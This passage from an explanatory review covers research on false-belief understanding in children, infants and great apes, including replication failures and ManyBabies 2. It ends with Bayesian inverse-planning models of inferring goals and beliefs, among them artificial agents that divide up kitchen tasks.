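At 44 months the right-hand side is zero, so the odds of a correct answer are even, or 50%. Each additional year multiplies the odds by 2.94, so children of 56 months answer correctly about 75% of the time. Children did reliably worse than chance up to 41 months and reliably better from 48 months.

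Most variations in the task made no difference. Children did equally well whether Maxi was a puppet or a real person, and whether the experimenter asked what he would think, say or do. They also did equally well on a test in which a child opens a crayon box, finds candies inside, and has to say what Mary, who hasn't looked in, will think it contains. Children were just as bad at recalling their own mistakes. Having expected crayons a minute earlier, many of the younger ones said that they had thought there were candies in the box all along. (Larger pools of data have since shown a small difference, with three-year-olds doing a little better on their own past beliefs than on other people's, and older children the reverse.)

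Four changes did help. The last column shows how many children would pass at 44 months, when half pass without the change:

| Change to the task | Odds of a right answer multiplied by | Children passing |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone moves the object to trick the character** | 1.90 | 66% |
| **The child helps to make the switch** | 1.96 | 66% |
| **The experimenter states or pictures the character's belief** | 1.92 | 66% |
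| **The object is gone, for example eaten** | 2.17 | 68% |

These changes helped older and younger children by about the same factor. Even when Wellman and colleagues combined trickery, a stated belief and a missing object in their model, children did not do reliably better than chance until 40 months. They therefore concluded that children's understanding of belief itself changes in these years. If three-year-olds already understood false beliefs and hard tasks merely hid this, easier tasks should have helped them most and brought them above chance.

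Country also made a difference, but only to the age at which children pass. At the age when half of American children pass, 69% of Australian children and 40% of Japanese children do. Baka children, from a hunter-gatherer people in Africa, and Quechua-speaking children in Peru improved with age in the same way.

This is strong evidence that something changes, but it is less clear what. The search for studies ended in January 1998, and in nearly all these tasks the child is asked a direct question. If three-year-olds struggle with something that all such tasks share, comparing the tasks cannot reveal it.

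Three-year-olds who fail are far from ignorant about minds. In 2004 Wellman and David Liu arranged several kinds of understanding in the order in which children usually master them. *Theory of Mind Development in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals* lists the steps, with sarcasm as a later addition at the end:

1. **Diverse desires:** two people can want different things.
2. **Diverse beliefs:** two people can believe different things about the same situation.
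3. **Knowledge access:** someone who has not looked in a box does not know what is in it.
4. **False belief:** someone can be wrong about what is in the box.
5. **Hidden emotion:** someone can feel one thing and show another.

Diverse beliefs come early because a child can pass that step without knowing who is right, so she doesn't have to set aside something she knows to be true. Desires are easier still, because wanting a cookie doesn't involve a claim about the world that could be false.

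### Why three-year-olds fail

Wellman and colleagues think that younger children don't understand that a belief represents the world and can misrepresent it. Others think that younger children do understand this, but that the test makes other demands that are too hard for them.

One possible reason younger children fail the test is that they have to inhibit the first answer that comes to mind, which is where the chocolate really is. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* describes an experiment by Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016) that removed this demand. In the story, Emma leaves her apple in a bowl, and somebody takes it away without the child learning where it has gone. Children aged two and a half said that Emma would look in the bowl. When the experimenters told them where the apple was, they pointed there instead.

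*Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* also offers another interpretation, that children suffer from a "curse of knowledge". Once they know where the apple is, they find it hard to appreciate that Emma doesn't. On the inhibition account, the child works out the right answer but blurts out the wrong one, while on the curse account she never works it out. The experiment does not distinguish between these accounts. Dennett's worry about familiar situations also applies, because a child could choose the bowl from memory of similar cases. The result is not typical, either. When Call and Tomasello hid the object's location from children in a different task in 1999, even four-year-olds found it as hard as the standard test.

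Children with better self-control tend to do better on false-belief tests. Josef Perner and Birgit Lang pooled several studies in 2000 and found a strong relation, with an effect size of 1.08. Children may need self-control to express an understanding they already have, which *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* calls the expression account, or to acquire that understanding, which it calls the emergence account. Only the expression account supports the view that three-year-olds already understand false belief.

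Others suspect that young children fail because they misunderstand the question. *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task*, which had a robot ask the question, attributes their failure to the difficulty of interpreting what the questioner means. A three-year-old might take "Where will Maxi look?" as a request to help him find his chocolate, and sensibly answer that it is in the drawer. Asking where he will look *first* should remove this misunderstanding. In the meta-analysis, however, wording that made the time clear helped only older children, perhaps because it made the question longer.

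Weak inhibition explains well why three-year-olds do worse than chance, since the object's real location draws them towards one wrong answer. It explains less well why so many of them only rise to about chance when the object is gone and there is no real location to draw them. They also do poorly when the experimenter has just told them what Maxi thinks. Limits on self-control and language probably account for some of the failures, but seem unlikely to account for all of them. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) disagree, largely because infants in their second year seem to expect people to act on false beliefs in tests that involve no questions.

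### Failing when Maxi is right

Researchers have also questioned whether the older children who pass really understand belief. Suppose Maxi sees his mother move the chocolate to the drawer, goes out for a moment and comes back. His belief is true, and both adults and three-year-olds say that he will look in the drawer. But Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020), in *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart*, describe several studies in which children began to fail this true-belief version at about four, just as they began to pass the false-belief version. These children said that Maxi would look in the cupboard, and most did not get both versions right until they were eight to ten.

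William Fabricius, a psychologist at Arizona State University, thinks that these children follow a rule he calls perceptual access reasoning, which says that people who can see a situation know about it and get things right, while people who can't see it don't know and get things wrong. When Maxi misses the move, the rule predicts that he will go to the wrong place, and since there are only two places, the child says the cupboard and passes. When Maxi sees the move but goes out and returns, he cannot see the chocolate through the closed drawer. The child treats this as a new situation in which Maxi doesn't know, and again says the cupboard. The rule would also produce the right answers in Wimmer and Perner's continuation, since a boy who gets everything wrong will mislead his friend and help his rival. Kaminski's chimpanzees responded in much the same way to a competitor who had missed the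 last step.

Adding a third box to the test shows whether a child understands Maxi's belief or just follows a rule that he will be wrong. If Maxi left his chocolate in the blue box and it is now in the green one, a child who understands his belief will say he will look in the blue box, while a child following the rule has no reason to prefer blue to red. Medical Xpress' *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (2021) reports that four- and five-year-olds in Fabricius's research guessed between the two empty boxes. Fabricius argues that children do not reliably understand false beliefs until they are six or seven.

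The developmental psychologist Hannes Rakoczy and his colleagues think the true-belief question confuses children because it is too easy. Everybody has watched the chocolate go into the drawer, so an adult has no obvious reason to ask where Maxi thinks it is. A four-year-old who has begun to wonder what speakers mean may conclude that the obvious answer must be wrong. To support this, Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür found that 31 children aged four to six failed the true-belief question but could say where an object was in an up-to-date photograph, which is just as trivial but does not involve anyone's beliefs. In some conditions, children also did better after a warning that some of the questions were meant for babies.

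Other predictions of this account did worse. Children still failed when the question came from a person or puppet who had missed the events and might really want to know the answer. They also failed when the character's belief changed during the story, which should have made the question less trivial. In a version without any verbal question, children aged four to seven all did well when the other person had a true belief, but only the seven-year-olds passed when the belief was false. This version is therefore little evidence about younger children who pass one and fail the other.

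Schidelko and Rakoczy's experiment with 165 children aged four to seven was a more direct test. In the standard true-belief story, a cat watches a flower move from one box to another, leaves and comes back. Children who had already passed a false-belief test correctly predicted where the cat would go only 20% of the time. In another version, a cow missed the move, and the experimenter asked about both animals. This version gives children more to remember, but makes the question about the cat less strange. If children used Fabricius's rule, they would say that both animals will go to the wrong box. Instead, most children answered correctly about both.

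Fabricius replied in 2026 that the older children produced this result, since the four-and-a-half-year-olds scored at chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, objected that he included children who failed the initial false-belief test. Among the children who passed it, every age group answered at least 75% of the true-belief questions correctly.

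They are right to look only at children who passed, because the puzzle is about those children. But the original sample had only about ten children of each age in each condition, and excluding those who failed leaves even fewer of the youngest. The cow may also have reminded children that the cat had seen the move and the cow had not, and on Fabricius's account such a reminder could help. A version with two animals and three boxes would be a better test. It is still more likely than not that many four-year-olds understand false belief, but a correct answer about Maxi with two hiding places is weaker evidence of it than psychologists long assumed. Rakoczy and Schidelko themselves now accept that children may have the concept and still sometimes use the simpler rule.

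Children who understand that Maxi is wrong can still fail to use what they know about someone's ignorance to predict what that person will do. Huemer and colleagues describe an experiment in which children learned that a rubber die was also an eraser. A puppet called Heinz, who had not learned this, watched the die go into one box and an ordinary eraser into another. Most four- to six-year-olds correctly said that Heinz did not know the die was an eraser. Yet when the experimenter asked where Heinz would go to get an eraser, they chose the box with the die as often as the one with the ordinary eraser.

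### Belief as a matter of coordination

All these explanations focus on changes within the individual child. Tomasello (2018), in *How children come to understand false beliefs*, argues that this focus is too narrow, and that children come to understand belief by coordinating with people whose perspectives sometimes conflict with their own. His account rests on shared intentionality, the ability and motivation to share goals and attention with others.

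An ape competing for food only needs to predict where her rival will go, and she can do this from what the rival has seen, without comparing the rival's view with her own. A child who talks and plays with others has to do more. If she says the chocolate is in the drawer and Maxi says it is in the cupboard, they are talking about the same chocolate and cannot both be right. To resolve the disagreement, she has to consider both perspectives and understand that there is an objective fact about which either or both of them could be wrong. Tomasello thinks this explains why infants and apes pass some false-belief tests, which only require them to track another individual, while only older children pass the classic ones.

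Tomasello's account explains well why a child must hold two versions of the world in mind at once, but critics dispute the ages it gives. In his wider theory, children become "second persons", partners whom others address and answer, when they acquire collective intentionality at about age three. Moll, Nichols and Mackey (2020), in *Rethinking Human Development and the Shared Intentionality Hypothesis*, argue that even infants relate to others in this way. Sauciuc and Persson question Tomasello's claim that performance follows a U-shaped curve, in which infants succeed, three-year-olds do worse and four-year-olds recover. The infants' successes come mostly from measures of where they look, and the three-year-olds' failures from their answers to questions, so the difference in tests may explain the dip.

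## Whether infants and apes also track false beliefs

Three-year-olds usually give the wrong answer about where Maxi will look, but the question itself may be part of the difficulty. Infants and apes can't answer such questions. Psychologists have therefore designed tests in which the subject only has to watch a scene, mostly using two measures of looking.

*Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* explains that the violation-of-expectation measure uses infants' tendency to look longer at scenes that contradict their expectations. If an infant looks longer when a woman searches for her toy in a place where she has no reason to think it is, the infant may have expected her to search somewhere else. For the anticipatory-looking measure, an eye tracker records where the infant looks just before the woman acts. If the infant looks at the box where she wrongly thinks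 her toy is, the infant seems to be predicting that she will search there.

A longer look comes after the event, so it shows at most that the infant noticed something unusual. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, point out that a longer look could reflect surprise, interest, confusion or preference. A look ahead is more informative, because it picks out one place before the event. But an infant who knows where the woman will reach may keep watching her face instead, which provides no usable data. Neither measure shows whether the infant has thought about a belief or followed a rule such as "people look for things where they last saw them".

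### Two studies of infants

In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon used the first of these measures with 15-month-olds. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) describes the key scene, in which an actor searched for an object in its new place although she had not seen it move there. The infants looked longer at this than at a scene in which she searched where she believed the object was. They seemed to expect people to act on false beliefs, nearly three years before most children can say where Maxi will look. Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman objected, also in 2005, that the infants might simply have associated the actor, the object and its old place, and then looked longer at a new combination.

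Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra wanted to record a prediction instead of a reaction. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, describe the films they showed to 25-month-olds. A woman stands behind a panel with two windows, and below each window is a box. A bear puppet puts a ball in one of the boxes. The windows light up, a chime sounds, and the woman reaches through the window above the ball. The toddlers saw this once for each box, as familiarisation, and then saw one of two test films:

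| | What the woman sees | What happens while she is turned away | Where she should expect the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1** | The bear puts the ball in the left box, then moves it to the right box | The bear takes the ball away | Right box |
| **Version 2** | The bear puts the ball in the left box | The bear moves it to the right box, then takes it away | Left box |

The woman then turned back, the windows lit up, and the film froze. In both versions the ball was gone by then, so the toddlers could not be looking at a box because the ball was in it. A toddler who always looked at the first box that had held the ball would be wrong in version 1, and one who always looked at the last box that had held it would be wrong in version 2.

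Southgate and her colleagues tested 36 toddlers and analysed the results of 20. Most of those left out had looked to the wrong window in the second familiarisation film. Most of the 20 looked first to the window where the woman should expect the ball. Other researchers later used versions of the films with adults, autistic people, deaf children and apes, and the study became one of the main arguments that infants can follow other people's beliefs.

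### Failed replications

Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, remade the films and showed them to 48 children aged two and three. They excluded 28, nearly all because the children had not looked to the correct door during familiarisation. Of the remaining 20, only 7 looked first to the correct door in the test. A second experiment with 78 toddlers also failed, although the films worked with 115 adults. In *Eighteen-month-olds' memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task*, 7 of 22 infants looked first to the correct side.

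Southgate and Csibra themselves took part in the replication by Kampis and colleagues, which showed the original films to 160 toddlers in Copenhagen and Budapest. The team excluded 70 of them for inattention, technical errors or a lack of usable looks. In the second familiarisation film, where the woman knew where the ball was, 49 of the remaining 90 (54%) looked first to the correct side. Of those 49, only 22 (45%) did so in the test, which is no better than chance.

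These toddlers hardly anticipated anything, even when nobody had a false belief. Kampis and colleagues therefore conclude that the films cannot test whether children this age understand false beliefs, so the failure is not evidence that they don't. They also suspect that the original result was luck. In 2007, 20 of 31 toddlers looked to the correct window during familiarisation, and toddlers looking at random would do at least that well about 7% of the time. The study may have kept toddlers who looked the right way by chance and then did so by chance again.

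Where adults look can also be a poor guide to what they predict. Kampis and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Leslie in which the object stayed in the second box instead of disappearing. Adults did not look ahead to where the person believed it was, though they could surely have said where the person would go.

### ManyBabies 2

ManyBabies is a consortium of laboratories that run the same infant experiments. Its second project brought together supporters and critics of the early findings, including researchers who had run original studies or failed replications. They started with a simpler test than false belief. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) tested whether 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months would look ahead differently depending on whether someone knew where another character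 was hiding. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, includes the full results from 47 laboratories.

In the new films, a bear chases a mouse through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. In four familiarisation films, the bear watches the mouse hide in one of the boxes and follows it there. In the test film, the mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. The bear either watches the move or is absent from before the mouse first leaves the tunnel until the mouse is in the second box. The bear then enters the tunnel, and the picture freezes for four seconds. A viewer who tracks what the bear knows should look more at the exit near the mouse when the bear has seen the move than when it has not.

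The new films solved part of the old problem, since both toddlers and adults reliably looked ahead to the correct exit during familiarisation. The next table gives the results of the first test film, as percentages of the time viewers spent looking at either exit. They are estimates from the project's statistical model:

| | Looking at the mouse's exit when the bear knew | Looking at the mouse's exit when the bear did not know |
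|---|---|---|
| **Adults** | 58% | 38% |
| **Toddlers** | 56% | 66% |

As predicted, adults looked more towards the mouse when the bear knew where it was. Toddlers did the reverse. Their first looks showed the same tendency, but the evidence was inconclusive. Older toddlers did no better than younger ones, and toddlers who had looked ahead well during familiarisation did no better than those who had not.

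One possible reason is that toddlers were watching the mouse. While it changed boxes, they shifted their gaze between the two animals about 1.3 times on average, versus 2.5 for adults, so many may not have noticed whether the bear was looking. They may also have been getting bored, since a film in which the bear watches the mouse hide resembles the four they had just seen, while one in which the bear leaves is new. The ManyBabies team thought of these explanations after seeing the results and has not tested them yet.

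Adults looked more towards the wrong exit when the bear was ignorant, even though an ignorant bear had no reason to prefer either one. Fabricius's rule that people who can't see a situation get it wrong would produce this pattern. But an adult who thought about it would consider the two exits equally likely, so even the adults' looks don't straightforwardly show what they thought.

The project tested whether toddlers distinguish knowledge from ignorance, not whether they track false beliefs, and it does not show that toddlers fail to understand ignorance. But a toddler who doesn't keep track of what the bear has seen cannot work out what it wrongly believes. Until someone shows that toddlers' looks reflect the difference between knowledge and ignorance, those looks are poor evidence that toddlers track false beliefs. The large sample did not solve this problem because, as McMillan and colleagues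 stress, testing more babies does not show what their looks mean.

The evidence from longer looking is also unsettled. Zimmer cites Lindsey Powell and colleagues, who argued in 2018 that infants could produce the findings that replicate just by distinguishing knowledge from ignorance, while the findings that require an understanding of belief do not replicate. In a survey of 65 studies, published that year, Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy found more failed and partial replications than successful ones, whichever measure was used.

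### Apes and King Kong

Kaminski's chimpanzees did not take a rival's false belief into account when they chose food. In 2016, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues adapted Southgate's test in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* to see whether apes' eye movements would show that they track false beliefs. They showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans films of a man in conflict with King Kong, an ape-like character, to keep the apes interested. In one film, King Kong hid in one of two haystacks. In the other, he stole the man's stone and hid it in one of two boxes. As in the toddlers' test, the man missed the last part of the action, and what he was looking for was gone when he came back. He then approached midway between the two hiding places, giving no sign of which he would choose.

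| | Apes tested | Looked at either place | Looked first where the man wrongly expected to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Haystacks** | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| **Boxes** | 30 | 22 | 17 |

Random looking would produce a split at least this uneven about 10% of the time in the haystack film, so that film alone is weak evidence. The figure is under 2% for the box film and about 0.1% for the 29 apes who saw both films. Krupenye and colleagues argue that the apes did more than recognise that the man was ignorant, since they looked towards the particular place where he should expect to find his target. But the researchers admit that the apes could have used the rule that people search where they last saw something.

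In 2014, Cecilia Heyes had already suggested a simpler explanation for where the toddlers looked. If they were not paying attention to the ball while the woman was turned away, they might have missed its later moves and looked for it in its old place. Eye-tracking data show that the apes did watch these moves. Heyes then proposed that the apes' looks came from general cueing effects, a form of what she calls "submentalizing", or processes of attention and memory that are not specifically about minds. For example, the man's return might remind the apes of the place they had linked with him, and they would look there.

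Heyes suggested a control that replaces the characters with inanimate objects. If cueing is enough, apes should still look to the same place. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues ran such a control in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (2017). The apes paid attention to the important events, but they looked ahead much less often and showed no significant preference for the "correct" place. This counts against cueing by movement and position alone, but the evidence is limited. Fewer looks make a preference harder to detect, and apes may care less about where an object will go than about a man chasing King Kong. The control also cannot exclude a rule that applies only to people.

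### Seeing through the barrier

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, 2019) tried to exclude rules about visible behaviour by building Heyes's goggles test into the King Kong films. They made two barriers covered in white cloth that looked identical from a distance, but an ape could see through only one of them from close up. Each of 47 apes spent a few minutes with one of the barriers while an experimenter showed it objects beside and behind the cloth. Later, all the apes watched the same film, in which the man hid behind such a barrier while King Kong moved the object to another box and then took it away.

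If the apes applied their own experience to the man, those who had experienced the opaque barrier should expect him to search the first box. Those who had experienced the see-through one should realise that he had watched the object leave, and have no reason to expect him to search either box. The 13 apes with the opaque barrier who looked at either box spent more time looking at the first one, while the 17 with the see-through barrier divided their time about equally. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (*p* = 0.033).

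But the apes' first looks, the measure that had shown an effect in 2016, did not differ between the groups. In the opaque group, 7 first looks went to the first box and 6 to the other. Kano and colleagues had also planned to use looking time, which other recent studies had found more consistent, but a modest result on one of two measures could easily be chance. The team had also started with black barriers in Kumamoto but dropped them from the analysis, partly because one chimpanzee was afraid of them.

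If the result holds up, it is the hardest to explain as behaviour-reading, because nothing in the film showed whether the man could see. Kano and colleagues also cite a food competition in which chimpanzees preferred to steal from behind a screen they knew was opaque, and a study in which 18-month-olds similarly used their own experience of a blindfold. Even so, an ape may understand from its own experience that the man can't see, and then apply the rule that people search where they last saw things, which would mean attributing sight to him but not necessarily a belief.

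### Helping someone who is wrong

Apes that look at the right box may still be unable to use their prediction. The helping task by Buttelmann and colleagues tested whether they can, with 34 apes at Leipzig Zoo that had all learned to unlock two boxes. A man put an object in one box and left. An assistant moved the object to the other box and locked both, either while the man was away or after he had come back to watch. In both cases, the man then tugged at the lid of the empty box, made a helpless gesture and pushed both boxes towards the ape.

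If the man had missed the move, he presumably wanted his object, so helping him meant unlocking the other box. If he had seen it, he presumably wanted the empty box open for some other reason. Apes unlocked the box with the object on 77% of trials when he had missed the move and 53% when he had seen it. They got a grape whichever box they chose, so they could not have learned the answer from the reward during the test.

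The 53% is a problem, because an ape that understood the situation should have unlocked the empty box much more often than the full one. Buttelmann and colleagues suggest that apes find it hard to see why anyone would want to open an empty box. The original 2009 infant version of the task gave a similar result with 16-month-olds, though 18-month-olds usually opened the box the man was tugging at. Zimmer lists a later study of infants' helping, by Beate Priewasser and colleagues, among the failed replications.

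The apes might also have followed a rule that a person who doesn't know where his object is wants it. In a second study, 29 apes either saw the man watch the object go into the first box or saw him leave while the assistant was still holding it. In both cases, he later tugged at the same empty box without knowing where the object was. The apes unlocked the box with the object on 72% of trials when he had a false belief, but on 50% when he had no idea where it was.

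This comparison is the best evidence in the ape studies that apes respond to more than a person's ignorance, but it doesn't require them to represent a belief as false. An ape could reason that the man has come back for the thing he left in this box, since he hasn't seen anyone take it out. The ape's response is also a useful kind of coordination, because the man gets what he wants even though he is looking in the wrong place.

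No outside group appears to have repeated any of these three positive studies. Josep Call is an author of all three, and many of the same apes took part. Twenty of the 34 apes in the first helping study were also in the 2016 study, as were most of the apes in the barrier study. The studies are therefore less independent than their different methods suggest. Gaze studies of monkeys have given mixed results. Two found no sign that monkeys track false beliefs, although the monkeys succeeded when the beliefs were true. A 2020 study reported that macaques do track false beliefs.

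### Four explanations

Baillargeon and others think that infants already understand false beliefs but can't show it in verbal tests, so a good enough wordless test should reveal the ability. They can reasonably say that the failed replications used films that did not make toddlers look ahead, but the films in ManyBabies 2 did. They have to argue that those films were too complicated, which is possible but makes it harder to explain why infants passed the more demanding original tasks.

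The psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that people have two systems for tracking beliefs. One is fast and takes little effort but is inflexible. It tracks where someone last encountered an object and uses this to predict where they will go. The other can reason about any belief, but it is slow, demands a lot of memory and attention, and develops later. In their account, infants and apes have only the fast system, while older children and adults have both.

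This would explain why young children can look at one place but name another. In a 1994 study by Wendy Clements and Perner, which Schuwerk and colleagues describe, a mouse called Sam wrongly believed that his cheese was in front of exit A. Most young three-year-olds looked at exit A when he was about to appear, but said he would come out of exit B.

The account also predicts that the fast system cannot track how an object appears to someone else. Suppose a toy is red on one side and blue on the other, and a man who sees each side separately thinks there are two toys. An observer needs to know how the toy appears to him to predict where he will look for the blue one, so the fast system should fail. Low and Watts reported in 2013 that people's eye movements showed this limit, but Scott and Baillargeon had reported in 2009 that 18-month-olds can attribute false beliefs about an object's identity.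 ManyBabies 2 is also hard to reconcile with this account, since a fast, early system should register whether a bear is watching.

Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2023) also divide the understanding of belief in two, but differently. They think that children first understand beliefs in practice, as infants and toddlers, by responding to a mistaken person they are dealing with, and can judge someone's perspective from the outside only at preschool age. This would explain why watching a film might be a bad test for toddlers. It also makes the helping tasks more important, and their results need to replicate for the account to be well supported.

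Simulation explains the barrier study naturally, since an ape that found it could not see through the cloth can imagine being behind it. The ape must then set aside its own knowledge that the object has gone, which three-year-olds seem to find difficult. An ape could also have learned that the cloth blocks sight and applied this to the man, as theory-theory would suggest. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

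Finally, the results may be artefacts of small samples, choices about whom to exclude, and cues unrelated to minds. This is now the best explanation of the 2007 toddler study. It is less convincing for the apes, who looked ahead much more in the King Kong films than in the inanimate control, and also unlocked the right box for a mistaken man. But the infant findings also came from several different tasks and seemed to support one another until other laboratories tried to repeat them.

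## Inferring goals and beliefs from actions

Experimenters have mostly studied whether apes and infants take others' mental states into account. They have studied much less how an observer could infer a particular goal or belief from a few movements. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) proposed an answer precise enough to run on a computer. A planner starts from a goal and some beliefs and works out what to do. In inverse planning, an observer starts from the action, assumes that the other person is more or less rational, and looks for the goals and beliefs that would make the action sensible. Cuzzolin calls the Bayesian version of this idea the mainstream way of handling uncertainty in machine theory of mind.

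That version uses Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities when new evidence comes in. Each hypothesis pairs a goal *g* with a belief *b*, and the evidence is a series of actions *a*₁ to *a*ₜ:

P(*g*, *b* | *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ) ∝ P(*g*, *b*) × P(*a*₁ | *g*, *b*) × … × P(*a*ₜ | *g*, *b*)

- P(*g*, *b*) is the prior, the probability the observer gives to this goal and belief before seeing any action.
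- P(*a*₁ | *g*, *b*) is a likelihood, the chance that someone with this goal and belief would take action *a*₁.
- P(*g*, *b* | *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ) is the posterior, the probability of this goal and belief after the observer has seen the actions.
- The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer works out the right-hand side for every hypothesis, then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

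If the other person learns something along the way, *b* changes from one action to the next.

The likelihoods contain the assumption of rationality. If the observer assumed perfect rationality, a single slip would rule out the true goal. Most models therefore make the probability of an action proportional to exp(*β* × value), where the value measures how well the action serves the goal, given the belief. When *β* is 0, every action is equally likely, so the observer learns nothing from watching. When *β* is large, the person almost always takes the best action. With *β* at 2.5 and two options whose values differ by one unit, the person takes the better one about 92% of the time.

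### An onion or a plate

Suppose Ana and Ben are cooking together without talking, and the dish still needs an onion and a plate. Ana thinks Ben is equally likely to fetch either. He takes a step towards the onions. The chance of this step is 0.8 if he wants an onion and 0.3 if he wants a plate, since he might be walking around the table to get one.

| | Onion | Plate | Probability that Ben wants the onion |
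|---|---|---|---|
| **Before he moves** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| **After one step** | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.73 |
| **After two steps** | 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 | 0.32 / 0.365 = 0.88 |

Whether Ana should now get the plate depends on how much time a mistake would waste. Suppose she saves 10 seconds by fetching the item Ben isn't fetching, and wastes 10 by fetching the same one. She could also wipe the counter, which saves 5 seconds whatever he does. If *p* is the probability that Ben wants the onion, getting the plate saves 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) seconds on average, which is more than 5 only when *p* exceeds 0.75. After one step, getting the plate would save 4.5 seconds on average, so she should wipe the counter. After two, it would save 7.5, so she should get the plate. If wiping the counter saved no time, she should get the plate after the first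 step.

### The food trucks

Ana knows that Ben can see the whole kitchen, so she is unsure only about his goal. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) studied cases where an observer has to work out goals and beliefs together. The researchers showed people animations of a hungry student, drawn as a triangle, looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit his campus, but there are only two parking spots. When he leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, then turns around and goes back to the Korean one.

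People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had expected the Mexican truck to be in the far spot. So they attributed to him a false belief and a desire for something that was not in the scene.

The model reaches the same conclusion. It calculates what the student can see from each position, how this should change his beliefs, and what he would then do under each possible set of preferences. The model applies a small penalty to each step he takes, so a detour past one truck is evidence that he hopes for something better.

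In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and his initial belief in 73 scenes. In the second, 176 people saw only the path he took and had to infer where each of three food carts stood. They knew he preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that A and B might be closed. In one scene, he looks at the north cart, walks on until he can see the west one, then returns to the north cart and eats there. If the west cart had been C, he would have gone on to look for A in the east. So the west cart must be A, which is closed, and the north cart must be B. Most people inferred this, and the model gave the same answer.

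Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Positions of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full model** | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| **Assumes the student knows where everything is** | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| **Ignores the effort of walking** | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
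| **Uses only cues from his movements** | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model that assumes the student knows everything can't represent a false belief, so its failure on beliefs is expected. It also does worse on desires, which supports Bennett's claim that nobody can read purposes from behaviour without assuming something about beliefs.

The model that uses only movement cues is a formal version of behaviour-reading. In the first experiment, it matched people's judgements about beliefs as well as the full model did, but only after Baker and colleagues fitted ten weights to people's ratings. They fitted 48 new weights for the second experiment, where it still did much worse than the full model. The full model used the same principles in both experiments, which is the advantage Bennett had claimed for mindreading.

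The model's fit to people's judgments about desires is less impressive than 73 scenes suggest, because the scenes fall into seven types, such as "checks the far spot and comes back". Once the type is known, the model's predictions for individual scenes barely help predict those judgments. The correlations also show only that the model's inferences match people's. They can't show whether the inferences are correct, because the triangle has no real desires.

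### Dividing the work

In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020; published as Wu et al., 2021) used inverse planning to let artificial agents divide up work without communicating. The agents use this method, called Bayesian delegation, in small grid kitchens modelled on Overcooked, a video game that many researchers use to test coordination. They have up to 100 time steps to chop, plate and deliver a dish.

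The hypotheses are now allocations of agents to sub-tasks. With two agents and two sub-tasks, there are four allocations. Either agent could chop the tomato while the other chops the lettuce, or both could work on the same vegetable. Allocations that are currently impossible start with a probability of zero, and quicker ones start with a higher probability. After every move, each agent updates these probabilities from what everyone has done, then acts on the most probable allocation. If this gives the agents different sub-tasks, each plans a route that keeps out of the other's way. If they share a sub-task, each works out the best joint plan as if it controlled both agents, then carries out its own part.

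The comparison agents each lack some part of the method. "Uniform priors" starts with all allocations equally likely, and "fixed beliefs" never updates its probabilities. "Divide and conquer" cannot share a sub-task, and "greedy" does whatever it can finish soonest, regardless of the others. The table gives the average number of time steps over nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, so lower is better:

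| Agent | Two of the same kind | Three of the same kind | Paired with the other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bayesian delegation** | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| **Uniform priors** | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| **Fixed beliefs** | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| **Divide and conquer** | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| **Greedy** | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

Bayesian delegation comes first in every column, but inference from the partner's actions seems to account for only a small part of its lead. The fixed-beliefs agent, which makes no such inference, was only about two steps slower in pairs, whether its partner was a copy of itself or one of the other agents. The divide-and-conquer and greedy agents did badly largely because some kitchens have a counter across the middle, so the agents must share a sub-task by passing food to each other.

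Inference helps more when the team is larger or the partner does not adapt. In teams of three, agents with fixed beliefs took about seven more steps than agents using Bayesian delegation. With a greedy partner, an agent using Bayesian delegation needed 58.9 steps and one with fixed beliefs needed 63.3. Agents that don't learn also get stuck when one is holding a plate, the other is holding a lettuce, and each needs the other to put something down, whereas with Bayesian delegation one of them gives way.

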